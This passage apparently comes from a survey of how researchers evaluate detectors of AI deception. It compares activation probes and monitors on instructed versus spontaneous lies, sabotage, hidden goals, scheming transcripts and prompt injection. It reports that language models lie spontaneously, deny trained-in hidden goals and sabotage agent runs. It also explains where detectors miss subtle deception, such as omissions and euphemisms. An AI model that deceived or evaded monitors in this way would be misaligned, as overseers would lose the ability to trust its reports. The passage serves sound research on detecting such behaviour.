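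As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only once the labeller's false positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured violation rate. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% would roughly double the measured rate.

### Constructed and natural positives

Because natural positives are scarce, researchers often construct positives by instructing a model to lie, giving it a role that requires deception, or asking another model to write examples. This produces enough positives for a narrow confidence interval on recall, but the interval applies only to constructed cases, and natural ones may be harder to detect.

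A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most examples of a rare kind of positive. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect deceptive answers from two Llama models. The AUROC was 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Most of the deceptive answers came from models with an added instruction to deceive, but 271 of 2,979 from the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 from the larger one were spontaneous. At the chosen threshold, the probes flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

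Sampling noise can't explain such low figures, since even the upper end of the exact confidence interval for the larger model is below 8%. Pooling spontaneous lies with instructed ones hid the low recall because so few of the lies were spontaneous. A detector that caught 99% of the larger model's instructed lies and 2% of its spontaneous ones would have an overall recall of 95%.

The researchers don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. Many of the spontaneous lies were subtle omissions or euphemisms, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest answer. In one example, a logistics system had let explosives through a checkpoint, and both the "deceptive" and the honest answers admitted it. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be label errors.

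*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports a smaller gap. Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 1.000 on new instructed examples and at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones. Training on spontaneous deception gave 0.981 on spontaneous examples and 0.999 on instructed ones, so instructed examples were the easier test for both probes. When the probes also had to name the type of deception, the one trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 92.5% for the one trained on spontaneous examples. Luikham tested a single model, Llama-3.1-70B.

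A probe can do well on instructed lies by detecting something other than lying. In many training sets, the prompt tells the model to lie in the positive examples and to be honest in the negative ones. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one, the model was told to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, and the true answer broke this rule while the false one followed it. All eight existing probes they examined failed at least one test. Some tracked whether the model had followed its instructions, and others tracked how likely the answer was. A new linear probe, trained partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three.

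In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question whether such examples should count as deception. They discuss a prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if writing fiction. An actor who speaks a false line isn't trying to deceive the audience. A detector of deceptive intent might therefore be right not to flag the answer, but the benchmark would count that as a miss. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on role-play might work on real deception, but argue that nobody can confirm this without clear examples of real deception.

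The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on the *Telling FIBS* dataset had an AUROC of 98.7% on long agent runs with sabotage, slightly above the 97.7% of the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The sabotage was instructed, so this doesn't settle whether the probes would detect uninstructed sabotage. The probes also distinguished two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, although researchers had trained that goal into only one of them. The text didn't show which denial was false, but one probe caught 94% of the lies with a false positive rate of 3%.

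These results are compatible with the failure on spontaneous lies. A flat denial of a goal is a plain falsehood, and the dataset deliberately excludes statements that are misleading but true. Detecting omissions and euphemisms is a different task, so a developer who wants to catch them can't infer recall from examples of outright lying, whether natural or constructed.

The concept being detected also affects how well constructed data represent natural cases. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes on one kind of real conversation and tested them on others. The median AUROC was 0.87 for detecting high-stakes situations, but only 0.59 for detecting whether a reply followed the user's instructions. Failures to follow instructions take many forms, such as an unjustified refusal or an embellished summary, and examples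 of one form don't represent the others. Instruction probes trained on synthetic data written from a general description reached an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the test distributions.

The way researchers construct test examples can also distort the false positive rate. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own detector of malicious instructions in the text that AI agents read. About two thirds of the test records were texts placed inside one of five fixed templates, and the template alone revealed whether a record was malicious. Adding a template to the same texts raised the detection rate from 86.0% to 98.0% and lowered the false positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2%.

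Constructed positives can still help developers choose between monitors, because the monitors can rank in the same order on natural cases even if their recall is much lower there. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), prompts that made a monitor better at detecting scheming in synthetic transcripts usually also made it better in more realistic tests.

A few natural positives are enough to reveal a large drop in recall from constructed cases. If a monitor catches 95% of constructed cases but only 5 of 20 natural ones, the exact 95% confidence interval for its natural recall runs from 9% to 49%. That interval is too wide to pin down the monitor's natural recall, but it rules out anything close to the 95% measured on constructed cases.
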